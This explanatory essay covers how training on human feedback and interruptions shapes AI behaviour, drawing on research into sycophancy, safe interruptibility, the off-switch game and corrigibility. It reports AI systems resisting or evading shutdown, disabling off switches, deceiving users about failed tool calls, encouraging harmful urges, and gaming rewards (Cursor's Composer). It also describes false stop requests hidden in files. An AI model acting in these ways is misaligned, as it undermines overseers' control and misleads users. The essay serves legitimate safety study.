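Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to put his savings into a weak business idea. The main reward signal favours a candid answer, while the rating signal favours a flattering one. The scores and weights here are invented, since OpenAI's posts don't give the real ones:

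| Answer | Main signal | Rating signal | Total with 10% weight on ratings | Total with 30% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Training favours the candid answer when ratings have a 10% weight but the flattering one when they have a 30% weight, even though the main signal still scores the candid answer higher. Adding a new signal can therefore weaken an existing safeguard that nobody has changed.

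Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two answers 55% of the time. Developers often turn such choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which would make the agreeable answer's reward higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. They also usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. If training fully optimises the reward minus this penalty, then:

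odds of an agreeable answer after training = odds before × (55/45)^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot initially gives agreeable answers half the time and β is 0.1, the odds of an agreeable answer rise from 1 to about 7.4, so 88% of its answers are agreeable. With β at 0.05, the figure is 98%. Real training combines more signals and may stop earlier, but the same effect can occur.

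Collecting more ratings would measure the 55% preference more precisely but would not remove it, just as ten loan officers who have read the same mistaken memo don't correct each other. *Rater State Bias* also summarises a mathematical analysis, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Roughly, training will make a model endorse users' views more often if the original model's answers that do so score higher on average than its other answers.

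### Meta's test with heart reactions

Han and colleagues compared three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
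|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In one conversation, the version with the highest weight on hearts kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

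Training on hearts, a rare reaction, changed many answers that nobody reacted to. For every 100,000 answers, the 28% increase meant about 28 more hearts, while about 2,080 more answers contained "bye".

This test is better evidence of cause than the GPT-4o incident, because the versions differed only in the weight on hearts. But it measured warmth and goodbyes, and did not examine whether the chatbot agreed with false or harmful claims. The reward model did sometimes give low scores to justified refusals, since people seldom put a heart on a refusal. The researchers relied on the separate safety signal to counter this.

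### Earlier experiments with simulated users

Before the ChatGPT incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied more serious harms in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told the model about harmful urges, such as taking drugs, and some gave positive ratings when it encouraged them, so it learned to do so. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from details about their character and still gave the others appropriate advice.

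In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false claims stopped, but the first model began to talk users out of booking instead. Adding safety data was not very effective either, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data.

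Standard tests for sycophancy and harmful language often showed no change in the trained models, and they showed none when only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers. The researchers designed the settings so that harmful answers would earn good ratings, and they used language models to play the users. The results show that this can happen, but not how often it happens with real people. They are also a reason not to rely on a single average sycophancy score before a release.

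### Cursor's frequent retraining

Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests a developer's next edit, which the developer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Rejecting a suggestion is an override that can also have a lasting effect, because Cursor trains the model on what developers accept and reject. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and that the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The training method requires developers' choices about the current version's suggestions, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions.

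Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model should therefore show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, developers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work. The gain came mostly from fewer unwanted interruptions.

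Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the company released new versions as often as every five hours. By Cursor's own figures, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often in an A/B test, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

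Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Composer then learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

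Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating harder to get away with, because they want to get their work done. The argument is more convincing for code than for conversation. A developer will probably notice if the agent doesn't fix her program, but a man may be delighted when a chatbot praises his weak business plan.

Cursor runs tests before each release to check that the model hasn't become significantly worse. Suppose each version is 0.5% worse than the last on some measure, too small a change to fail a test. After 30 versions, or about six days at one every five hours, the model would be 14% worse. Comparing each version with a fixed older one, as well as with the previous one, would make this drift easier to catch.

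### Limits on the use of ratings

In its May 2025 post, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and planned to let volunteers try some updates first. In its first post, it had also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose from several default personalities. That choice would let a user who wants a warmer chatbot have one without changing it for everyone else. OpenAI made these commitments just after the failure, so they are not evidence of how well the safeguards later worked.

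Nie and colleagues describe stricter limits on ratings at Meta, based on work up to April 2025. They trained models to predict thumbs-up reactions but found these models unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often withheld the thumbs-up when a chatbot asked a useful question and saved it for the final answer, so the models favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

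Meta therefore used predicted thumbs-up reactions as only one of the scores for ranking sample answers, and trained the next model to imitate the best ones. The main reward came from trained annotators' choices between answers, which the researchers could check and filter more carefully.

Training could over-optimize even that reward. For version 12 of the chatbot, the reward model preferred the new answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user prompts, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. In a live test, a measure of chatbot use fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. They now aim for a preference rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. But Meta's goal was still to increase engagement, so these limits wouldn't necessarily prevent flattery that keeps people talking.

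A company may also need to check more than the model it has rolled back. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published in 2026, traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures to the training of its "Nerdy" personality. The habit came from a reward that OpenAI had designed, not from user ratings. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, or about 78 times the rate in other responses. The habit still spread to other personalities. This can happen when developers reuse a model's answers in later training, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*.

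OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it had the same habit even though it never offered that personality.

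## Reinforcement learning agents designed not to learn from interruptions

OpenAI removed the reward that caused ChatGPT's goblins only after its models had learned from it. Developers can also choose a learning rule under which some human actions never affect what a system learns. This makes sense when a person stops a machine for a reason unrelated to its task, such as letting someone walk past.

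*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Its designers want it to go out because the boxes outside matter more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot gets no reward on those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors. The designers chose the right rewards, but the interruptions changed the task the robot was learning.

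A robot could also learn to interfere with its stop button. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a robot that sometimes tries random movements, one of which blocks the way to the button. Nobody can stop the robot on that trial, so it works for longer and receives more reward, and training makes the movement more likely. The robot can learn this without knowing what the button does. If being stopped brought more reward than working, the robot could learn to seek interruptions.

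### The interruption scheme

In Orseau and Armstrong's model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's own policy with another one, such as "stand still" or "step away from the edge". The learning software treats the imposed actions as if the agent had chosen them. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- *I*(*s*), a number from 0 to 1, states how strongly the situation *s* calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when an operator has pressed the button.
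- θ, also from 0 to 1, limits the chance that the interruption takes effect.
- πINT is the policy that the agent follows while interrupted.

If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that the interrupted agent takes action *a* is:

INT(π)(*a* | *s*) = θ *I*(*s*) πINT(*a* | *s*) + (1 − θ *I*(*s*)) π(*a* | *s*)

With *I* at 1 and θ at 0.9, the agent obeys the button 90% of the time and follows its own policy otherwise. The design deliberately lets the agent ignore the button sometimes, because an agent that always has to turn back at the same point never finds out what lies beyond it, so it can't learn the best way to do its task. As training continues, θ has to rise towards 1.

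An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't prevent its own policy from becoming as good, in the limit, as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. This must hold for any choice of *I* and πINT, under some schedule that raises θ to 1. Orseau and Armstrong compare the two policies in the situations the interrupted agent reaches. The strong version of the definition requires the gap in expected reward to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires only that the gap's average over time shrink to zero.

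For worlds with a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, the proofs also require the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often, while its random exploratory moves become rarer. Under one suitable schedule, the agent makes a random move with probability *c*/√*n* on the *n*th visit to a situation, and θ is set to 1 − *c*′/√*n*, where *c* and *c*′ are constants greater than 0 and at most 1.

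### Two routes and an operator

Suppose a robot can take either of two routes. The long route earns a reward of 8. The short route leads to a doorway, where going forward earns 10 and turning back earns 0. An operator at the doorway forces the robot to turn back half the time.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning methods. Both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimate the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, the software moves the estimate towards the reward *r* it has just received plus the value of what comes next, in the new situation *s*′:

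Q-learning: *Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Sarsa: *Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

α is the learning rate, as in the update rule for pushes, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. In Q-learning, "max" selects the most valuable action available in the new situation. In Sarsa, *a*′ is the action the robot takes there, even if an operator imposed it.

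Q-learning and Sarsa both learn that going forward through the doorway is worth 10 and turning back is worth 0. They differ in the value they give the short route that leads there. Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.1, and the current estimate for the short route is 10. The operator then turns the robot back. Q-learning still uses the value of going forward, so its estimate stays at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10. Sarsa uses the value of turning back, so its estimate falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Three such interruptions in a row reduce Sarsa's estimate to 7.29, below the long route's 8.

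If the robot kept using the short route, Sarsa's estimate would settle around 5, the average of 10 and 0. The Sarsa robot therefore learns to take the long route, where it doesn't meet the operator. The Q-learning robot values the short route at 10 and keeps using it.

Sarsa's estimate is accurate. With the operator at the doorway, the short route earns an average of 5, so the Q-learning robot gives up 3 points per trip. A Sarsa robot would switch to the long route once the operator turned it back more than 20% of the time. Q-learning gives the better answer only if the designers want the robot to disregard the operator, for example because nobody will stand at the doorway after training.

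Orseau and Armstrong use a similar two-state example to prove that an agent that maximises reward under interruptions is not safely interruptible. An agent that ignores interruptions would earn a total of 2 if left alone, but no more than 1.75 if operators interrupted it at least half the time. An agent that stays away from the point of interruption earns 1.8, so avoiding the operator earns the most under interruption.

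### Repairing Sarsa

Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safely interruptible by changing the action used in its update. Their version, Safe-Sarsa, draws *a*′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the operator imposed. If the operator turns the robot back when its policy would have sent it forward, the update uses 10. The policy still includes some random moves, which lower the estimate slightly at first, but this effect fades as those moves become rarer.

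*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes the same repair as an extra reward that cancels the effect of the interruption:

*C* = α γ [*Q*(*s*′, own action) − *Q*(*s*′, imposed action)]

In the doorway example, *C* is 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 1, which raises Sarsa's estimate from 9 back to 10. Q-learning needs no such reward because its update doesn't depend on which action comes next.

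Designers would struggle to set this compensation by hand. Riedl and Harrison point out that too little leaves the agent better off without the button, while too much could reward it for being stopped. The formula avoids this guesswork but relies on the agent's current estimates, which may be poor early in training.

### The off-switch test

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested two agents that used neural networks instead of tables. A gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves one cell at a time. In the off-switch environment, the shortest path to the goal runs through a corridor with an interruption cell. An agent that enters that cell has a 50% chance of being held there until the episode ends. The agent can also take a longer path over a button that disables the interruption.

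Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and each step subtracts 1. An interrupted episode lasts 100 steps and therefore scores −100, so the short path earns less than −25 on average. The detour adds only a few steps and always lets the agent reach the goal. The agent therefore earns much more by pressing the button, although the designers wanted the agent to leave it alone. To measure whether it did, they used a separate score, hidden from the agent, that counted only the episodes without an interruption.

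Leike and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps, repeated this 20 times from different random starting points, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C, which learns from the results of its current policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted. This suggests that the theory can apply to neural networks, but the evidence comes from one small board and two agents that differ in many other ways.

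Rainbow's result also depended on which action the software recorded. When the interruption replaced the agent's move left with a move up, the software had to record "up". If it had recorded "left", the data would have shown that moving left leaves the agent stuck, and Rainbow could have learned to avoid the corridor. Leike and colleagues had to change their code to record the imposed action.

### Which learning rules ignore interruptions

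Researchers first explained such results by dividing methods into on-policy and off-policy ones. An on-policy method, such as Sarsa, learns the value of the policy that the agent is following. An off-policy method, such as Q-learning, can learn about a different policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this division doesn't predict how an agent responds. They analysed what different methods learn when something changes an action between the agent's choice and its execution:

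| Method | How it judges what comes next | What it can learn from interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | By the best available action | Nothing |
| Safe-Sarsa | By an action from the agent's own policy | Nothing |
| Sarsa | By the action that actually happens | To avoid places where interruptions occur |
| Evolution strategies | By the total reward of a whole policy | To avoid those places, and to avoid actions that trigger an interruption |

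Sarsa and Safe-Sarsa are both on-policy but respond differently to interruptions. Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and favour those that earn the most reward, so behaviour that reduces interruptions can spread. An agent might hide from its supervisor or choose behaviour that looks acceptable to whatever decides when to interrupt. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment in which an agent learned to fool a filter meant to block its bad actions.

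However, a method that ignores every change to its actions also ignores damage. In another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent can drink whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50. After drinking, 90% of its moves are random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning values the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. With a Sarsa update, Rainbow learned to avoid the whisky.

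A designer would usually want a robot not to learn from an operator's interruptions, but still to notice that a fall has damaged its motor. Safe-Sarsa could do both if the software marked the interruptions. For marked steps, it would learn using an action chosen by the robot's own policy. For all other steps, it would use the action the robot actually took, even if a faulty motor had changed it.

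### Several agents learning at once

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam sits in the front car and often brakes by hand, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car loses a little reward for driving too close but gains more by getting to its destination sooner. It therefore learns to tailgate from Adam's interruptions, even though nobody ever interrupts Bob's car itself. Adam can still override his own car but no longer dares to, even when there is snow on the road.

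Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't fit this case well, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other car does. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that interruptions still let agents explore enough and don't change what an agent learns from a given action in a given situation.

Q-learning meets this requirement if each agent observes what all the others do. But each agent's table must then cover every combination of actions in every situation, and ten agents with four actions each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Developers therefore often let each agent track only its own actions, and in that case Q-learning alone does not meet the requirement.

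El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. To use illustrative numbers, suppose agent B has settled on 0, so agent A earns 1 by choosing 0. An operator then forces B to choose 1 in 60% of the rounds. Choosing 0 now earns A an average of 0.4, and choosing 1 earns 0.6, so A switches. Q-learning doesn't protect A, because the interruptions have changed the average reward for each of its choices.

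Their solution is to tell every agent when an operator has interrupted any of them, and to discard the interrupted rounds. A then learns only from the 40% of rounds in which B chose freely, and choosing 0 is worth 1 again. But the method can waste a lot of data. If operators independently interrupt each of ten agents in 10% of rounds, only about 35% of the rounds remain.

Discarding rounds also works only if an interruption depends on the situation and the chosen action, not on the result. Suppose an operator grabs a robot whenever it starts to slip, and the software discards those rounds. The remaining data will make it look as if the robot never slips on that floor. El Mhamdi and colleagues exclude such cases from their model, but a real operator may well wait to see the result before intervening.

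### Continuing the task in a simulation

Riedl and Harrison propose letting the agent keep earning reward during an interruption. In their design, pressing the button disconnects the software from the robot's sensors and motors and connects it to a simulation of the same place and task. The operator can then move the real robot to safety by remote control. The software continues the job in simulation, so it has no loss of reward to learn from.

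Returning to the real world is harder, because the robot may now be far from its work and would lose reward on the way back. Riedl and Harrison therefore have a non-learning copy of the agent drive the robot back while the original continues in the simulation. The original takes over only when the robot reaches a situation that gives the highest immediate reward the agent has ever received.

Riedl and Harrison tested the idea in a gridworld where the agent earned 10 points for each step in its work cell and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. Over 1,000 steps, an agent earned 9,967 points if nobody pressed the button and 5,655 if a simulated person began pressing it after training had ended. The difference is how much an agent could gain by learning to disable the button. They report that the basic approach worked in preliminary tests, but only in simple gridworlds.

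The simulation would have to be very accurate. If the task were harder in the simulation, the agent could learn to avoid the button, and if it were easier, the agent could learn to press the button itself. A warehouse robot would need a realistic copy of the shelves, the boxes and the people moving among them. Q-learning can ignore interruptions without a simulation, as long as the software records the imposed actions. A simulation might be more useful for learning methods that can't be fixed so simply.

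### What the guarantee leaves out

Safe interruptibility guarantees what an agent learns only in the limit, and real training ends much sooner. Under the schedule given earlier, with *c*′ at 1, the button works 90% of the time in a given situation after 100 visits and 99% of the time after 10,000. Orseau and Armstrong also offer a schedule based on the total number of steps *t*, with θ = 1 − *c*′/log *t*. Under that schedule, the button reaches 90% after about 22,000 steps and 95% after about 485 million. The button is therefore least reliable early in training, when an operator is most likely to need it.

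This problem is smaller than it appears from the figures. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that such schedules account for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice. At the doorway, the operator turns the robot back only half the time, so the robot would still learn what is beyond it even if the button always worked.

Orseau and Armstrong also leave open what to do about scheduled interruptions. If a robot shuts down at 2 a.m. every night, its owner wants it to put down anything it is carrying beforehand, but a robot that acts as though nobody will stop it won't prepare.

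*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the broader objection that the method changes only what an agent learns after an actual interruption, so it doesn't cover an agent that foresees one. If an agent planning towards a goal works out that it must keep running to reach it, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even before anyone tries to do so. It would also have no reason to preserve the code that makes it interruptible.

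Orseau and Armstrong proved a weak form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that plans ahead and can learn any deterministic, computable environment. But in their model the interruption is part of the agent, not of the world it learns about, so the agent plans as if it will always carry out the actions it chooses. Yudkowsky's objection applies to an agent whose model of the world includes its own off switch. Some researchers have proposed that such an agent should instead reason about why a person wants to switch it off.

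Ignoring interruptions is also a mistake when the operator has noticed a real error. Suppose the floor beyond the doorway is slippery, and the operator turns the robot back to prevent a fall. Q-learning still values the short route at 10, so the operator has to keep stopping the robot, much as the pilots had to keep reversing MCAS.

Frye and Feige (2019), in *Parenting*, take the opposite approach and train an agent directly on human guidance. In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent pauses and asks a person to choose between two actions. In a gridworld where the agent could fall into water, ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 2,300 falls before the agent learned the best policy. A cautious version of their method averaged 0.6 falls, after about 49 requests for guidance.

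The researchers also tested the method in the off-switch gridworld. In 100 training runs, each with 50 requests for feedback, the agent never learned to press the button. But a program simulated the person's feedback without error, including a preference for leaving the button alone. A real supervisor might not recognise every action that makes an agent harder to stop.

A robot could have separate controls for neutral stops and for corrections. A neutral stop would leave its value estimates unchanged, as in Safe-Sarsa. If an operator corrects the robot for walking onto a wet floor, the correction should lower the estimated value of doing so, without adding a penalty for being stopped. Such a penalty would give the robot a reason to avoid the operator as well as the floor.

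### Language-model agents that receive a request to stop

In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the operator replaces the agent's action, so the agent can't refuse. But people often try to stop a language-model agent by sending it a message, which leaves the model to decide whether to stop. *The Law of Stop* (2026) observes that even a firmly worded instruction is only one more consideration for the model to weigh.

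In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models respond to requests to stop. They inserted the requests into records of unfinished work, using six wordings and ten points in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from a trusted operator.

The models nearly always stopped, though none complied in every scenario. They failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on a set of software repairs, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

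The models' stated reasons for continuing were often that the request looked suspicious, that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Some continued even after the signature check confirmed the request. The rates include some milder cases, though. In 18.5% of the developer-session responses counted as failures, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone.

In separate runs without the signature check, every model's rate of failing to stop rose on at least one of the two sets of tasks, and Qwen's rose to 47.5% on the command-line tasks. These runs also left out the description of a trusted operator and the reminder to verify the request, so the increases may not be due to the missing signature check alone.

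An agent that obeys every message telling it to stop has a different weakness, because false messages can stop it too. Biyani and colleagues hid false requests to stop in files and query results that the agents read during their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 false requests, while Qwen stopped for none. Orseau and Armstrong had anticipated this problem. They wanted an agent to be interruptible only in ways its designers specify, such as by a digitally signed message.

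*The Law of Stop* cautions that studies of shutdown resistance use stylised dilemmas, that models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody knows how often resistance happens in real use. Biyani and colleagues partly addressed the second problem with tests based on real developer sessions, which outside judges found harder to recognise as tests. But their study measured how finished models respond to a request, not whether interruptions during training had taught them to resist. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without interruptions.

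A developer can also stop an agent without the model's cooperation. *The Law of Stop* explains that a model's output has no effect until the surrounding program executes it, so whoever controls that program can halt the agent. Halting the agent stops it this time, but doesn't determine what a later version of the model will learn. If the developer trains the model on the halted sessions and scores each one as a failed task, training could favour behaviour that makes a halt less likely, just as the warehouse robot learned to stay indoors because of the rain.

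## The off-switch game: whether learning from overrides weakens the reason to obey them

Safe-Sarsa and similar methods keep interruptions out of what an agent learns. An agent could instead treat an override as evidence. If a person reaches for the off switch, she has probably noticed a problem that the agent has missed, so the agent has a reason to let her press it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this reason is strong enough for the agent to allow the shutdown. This reason depends on the agent being unsure what the person wants, and learning from her decisions tends to reduce that uncertainty.

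### Three choices for the robot

In the game, a robot's objective is to do what is best for a person, but only she knows whether the action it is considering is good. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means telling the person what it plans to do and waiting for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

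Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot defers and she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 20 = 5.3. The table compares this robot with one that has learned more and puts the probability of a good action at 0.99.

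| What the robot does | Value at 0.6 | Value at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a person who never errs | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defers to a person who errs 5% of the time | 5.3 | 9.4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a person who never errs than by acting on its own, however confident it is. Her decision gives the robot information about whether the action is good, and the robot loses nothing by waiting for it. This wouldn't be true if something random, such as lightning, triggered the switch, because the robot would learn nothing about the action.

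If a person errs 5% of the time, the robot stops deferring to her once its estimated probability that the action is good passes about 97.4%. At that level, a press of the switch would lower the probability to about 67%, where acting has an expected value of 0. Above it, acting has a positive expected value even after a press, so her decision no longer changes what the robot does. Suppose the robot is at 99% and she presses the switch. She is 19 times as likely to do this if the action is bad (95% against 5%), so the probability falls to about 84%. By the robot's estimate, acting is still worth about +5.2 and the press was probably a mistake.

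A machine can be right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler does not, so showing him an off switch would be irresponsible.

### How learning uses up the reason to defer

If the person allows the action once, the robot's probability rises from 60% to 96.6%, and it still defers the next time. If she allows the same action again, the probability rises to 99.8%, and from then on the robot acts without asking.

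An override can also make the robot stop deferring to her. If her first decision is to press the switch, the probability that the action is good falls from 60% to about 7%. Deferring is now worth slightly less than 0, because she might allow a bad action by mistake, so the robot switches itself off without asking. If she pressed the switch in error, she gets no chance to correct it. In both cases, she loses her say over the action because the robot has learned from her earlier decisions. As with the loan officers, these figures assume that her mistakes are independent.

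The robot may even have a reason to disable its switch before it has learned anything. In the original game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call an important limitation. Suppose the robot could disable the switch, watch her for a while without penalty, and learn with 99% accuracy whether she wants the action. If the robot starts out 60% confident that she does, this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.01 × 20 = 5.86, compared with 5.3 for deferring.

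Yudkowsky describes the general difficulty in *Problem of fully updated deference*. An agent unsure of its objective may accept being shut down because people know more about that objective. But it would often do better to study people until it has learned all it can, and then pursue its final estimate of the objective. At that point it has no further reason to defer, and if it foresees this, it has a reason to avoid being shut down now.

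Yudkowsky argues that if designers made the uncertainty impossible to resolve, they would also remove the agent's reason to defer. The agent defers only if it expects people's behaviour to follow the right objective, and in that case it can learn the objective by watching them. If no observation could reveal the objective, the agent would act on an average of the possibilities, much as if it had a fixed objective. For example, an agent that couldn't find out whether its goal was to make paperclips or staples might fill half the universe with each.

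None of this is harmful if the final estimate is right, because the robot will then disobey people only when they are mistaken. But an agent can be uncertain about details and still have the wrong goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent whose objective is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist if people tried to turn it off to stop it drugging them.

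### When the robot's model is wrong

The proof that a robot does better by deferring assumes that it has the right set of possible objectives and interprets the person's choices correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses an example to show the effect a single programming error can have. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50.

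In 10% of cases, the robot's software has a plus sign where there should be a minus sign. The risky option then appears to be worth 2 or 54, so the faulty robot takes it whatever she orders. The robot is uncertain about θ but not about the sign, so it never treats her orders as evidence that the sign is wrong. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which results in a loss of 50 and lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever she does.

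Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot calculates that carrying on is worth more. If designers hard-code the robot to obey, the person can order the safe option and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one, which gives an average result of +0.9. But if the robot can go around the place where the command works, the faulty robot does so.

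Carey concludes that a shutdown button has to work when other parts of the system have failed. He proposes putting a small module that engineers could check rigorously in a system that has no incentive to remove or damage it and a small incentive to keep it. He thinks it is feasible to describe such a system mathematically, but he does not build one.

Strict obedience can also produce worse results. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and acts on that estimate. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the second robot has a correct model, the obedient robot does worse on average. As the second robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows orders only when they are the best ones. Its eventual advantage is largest with people who make many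 mistakes, although it takes longer to learn from them.

In simulations, however, a robot whose model left out features the person cared about disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than the obedient robot. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often and still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards too many features, although Bobu and colleagues saw a risk of false explanations in long feature lists.

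Milli and colleagues also propose a trial period. The robot obeys its first ten orders, and for each one it works out what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. If its model has the right features, it would nearly always have done what the person ordered. If it would often have done something else, its model is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not make the others perform worse.

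Carey points out that this check would miss an error in how the robot classifies actions. Suppose the software treats a better action and a worse one as the same, and always carries out the worse. The robot still predicts the person's orders perfectly during the trial. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will then ignore every shutdown order.

### Keeping the robot uncertain and modelling the person better

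Designers can try to keep the robot highly uncertain about what the person wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it has some of this uncertainty. The paper advises designers to avoid machine-learning models that don't account for their own uncertainty, because a robot that relies on one may disable its switch.

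Extra uncertainty makes the robot less useful. In the example, a robot that is rightly 99% sure gives up about 0.3 units each time it defers, or about 305 over 1,000 actions, not counting the person's time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a balance in which a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it becomes too inefficient to be worth having. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. This is a problem for the approach because the agents with the most options may be the ones people most need to be able to stop.

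Another reply is to give the robot a better model of how people behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that watching someone act can leave a robot unsure of her goal even if she never makes a mistake. Suppose action A is the only best choice under one goal, while A and B are equally good under another. If the goals start out equally likely and she does A, the probability of the first goal rises only to two-thirds.

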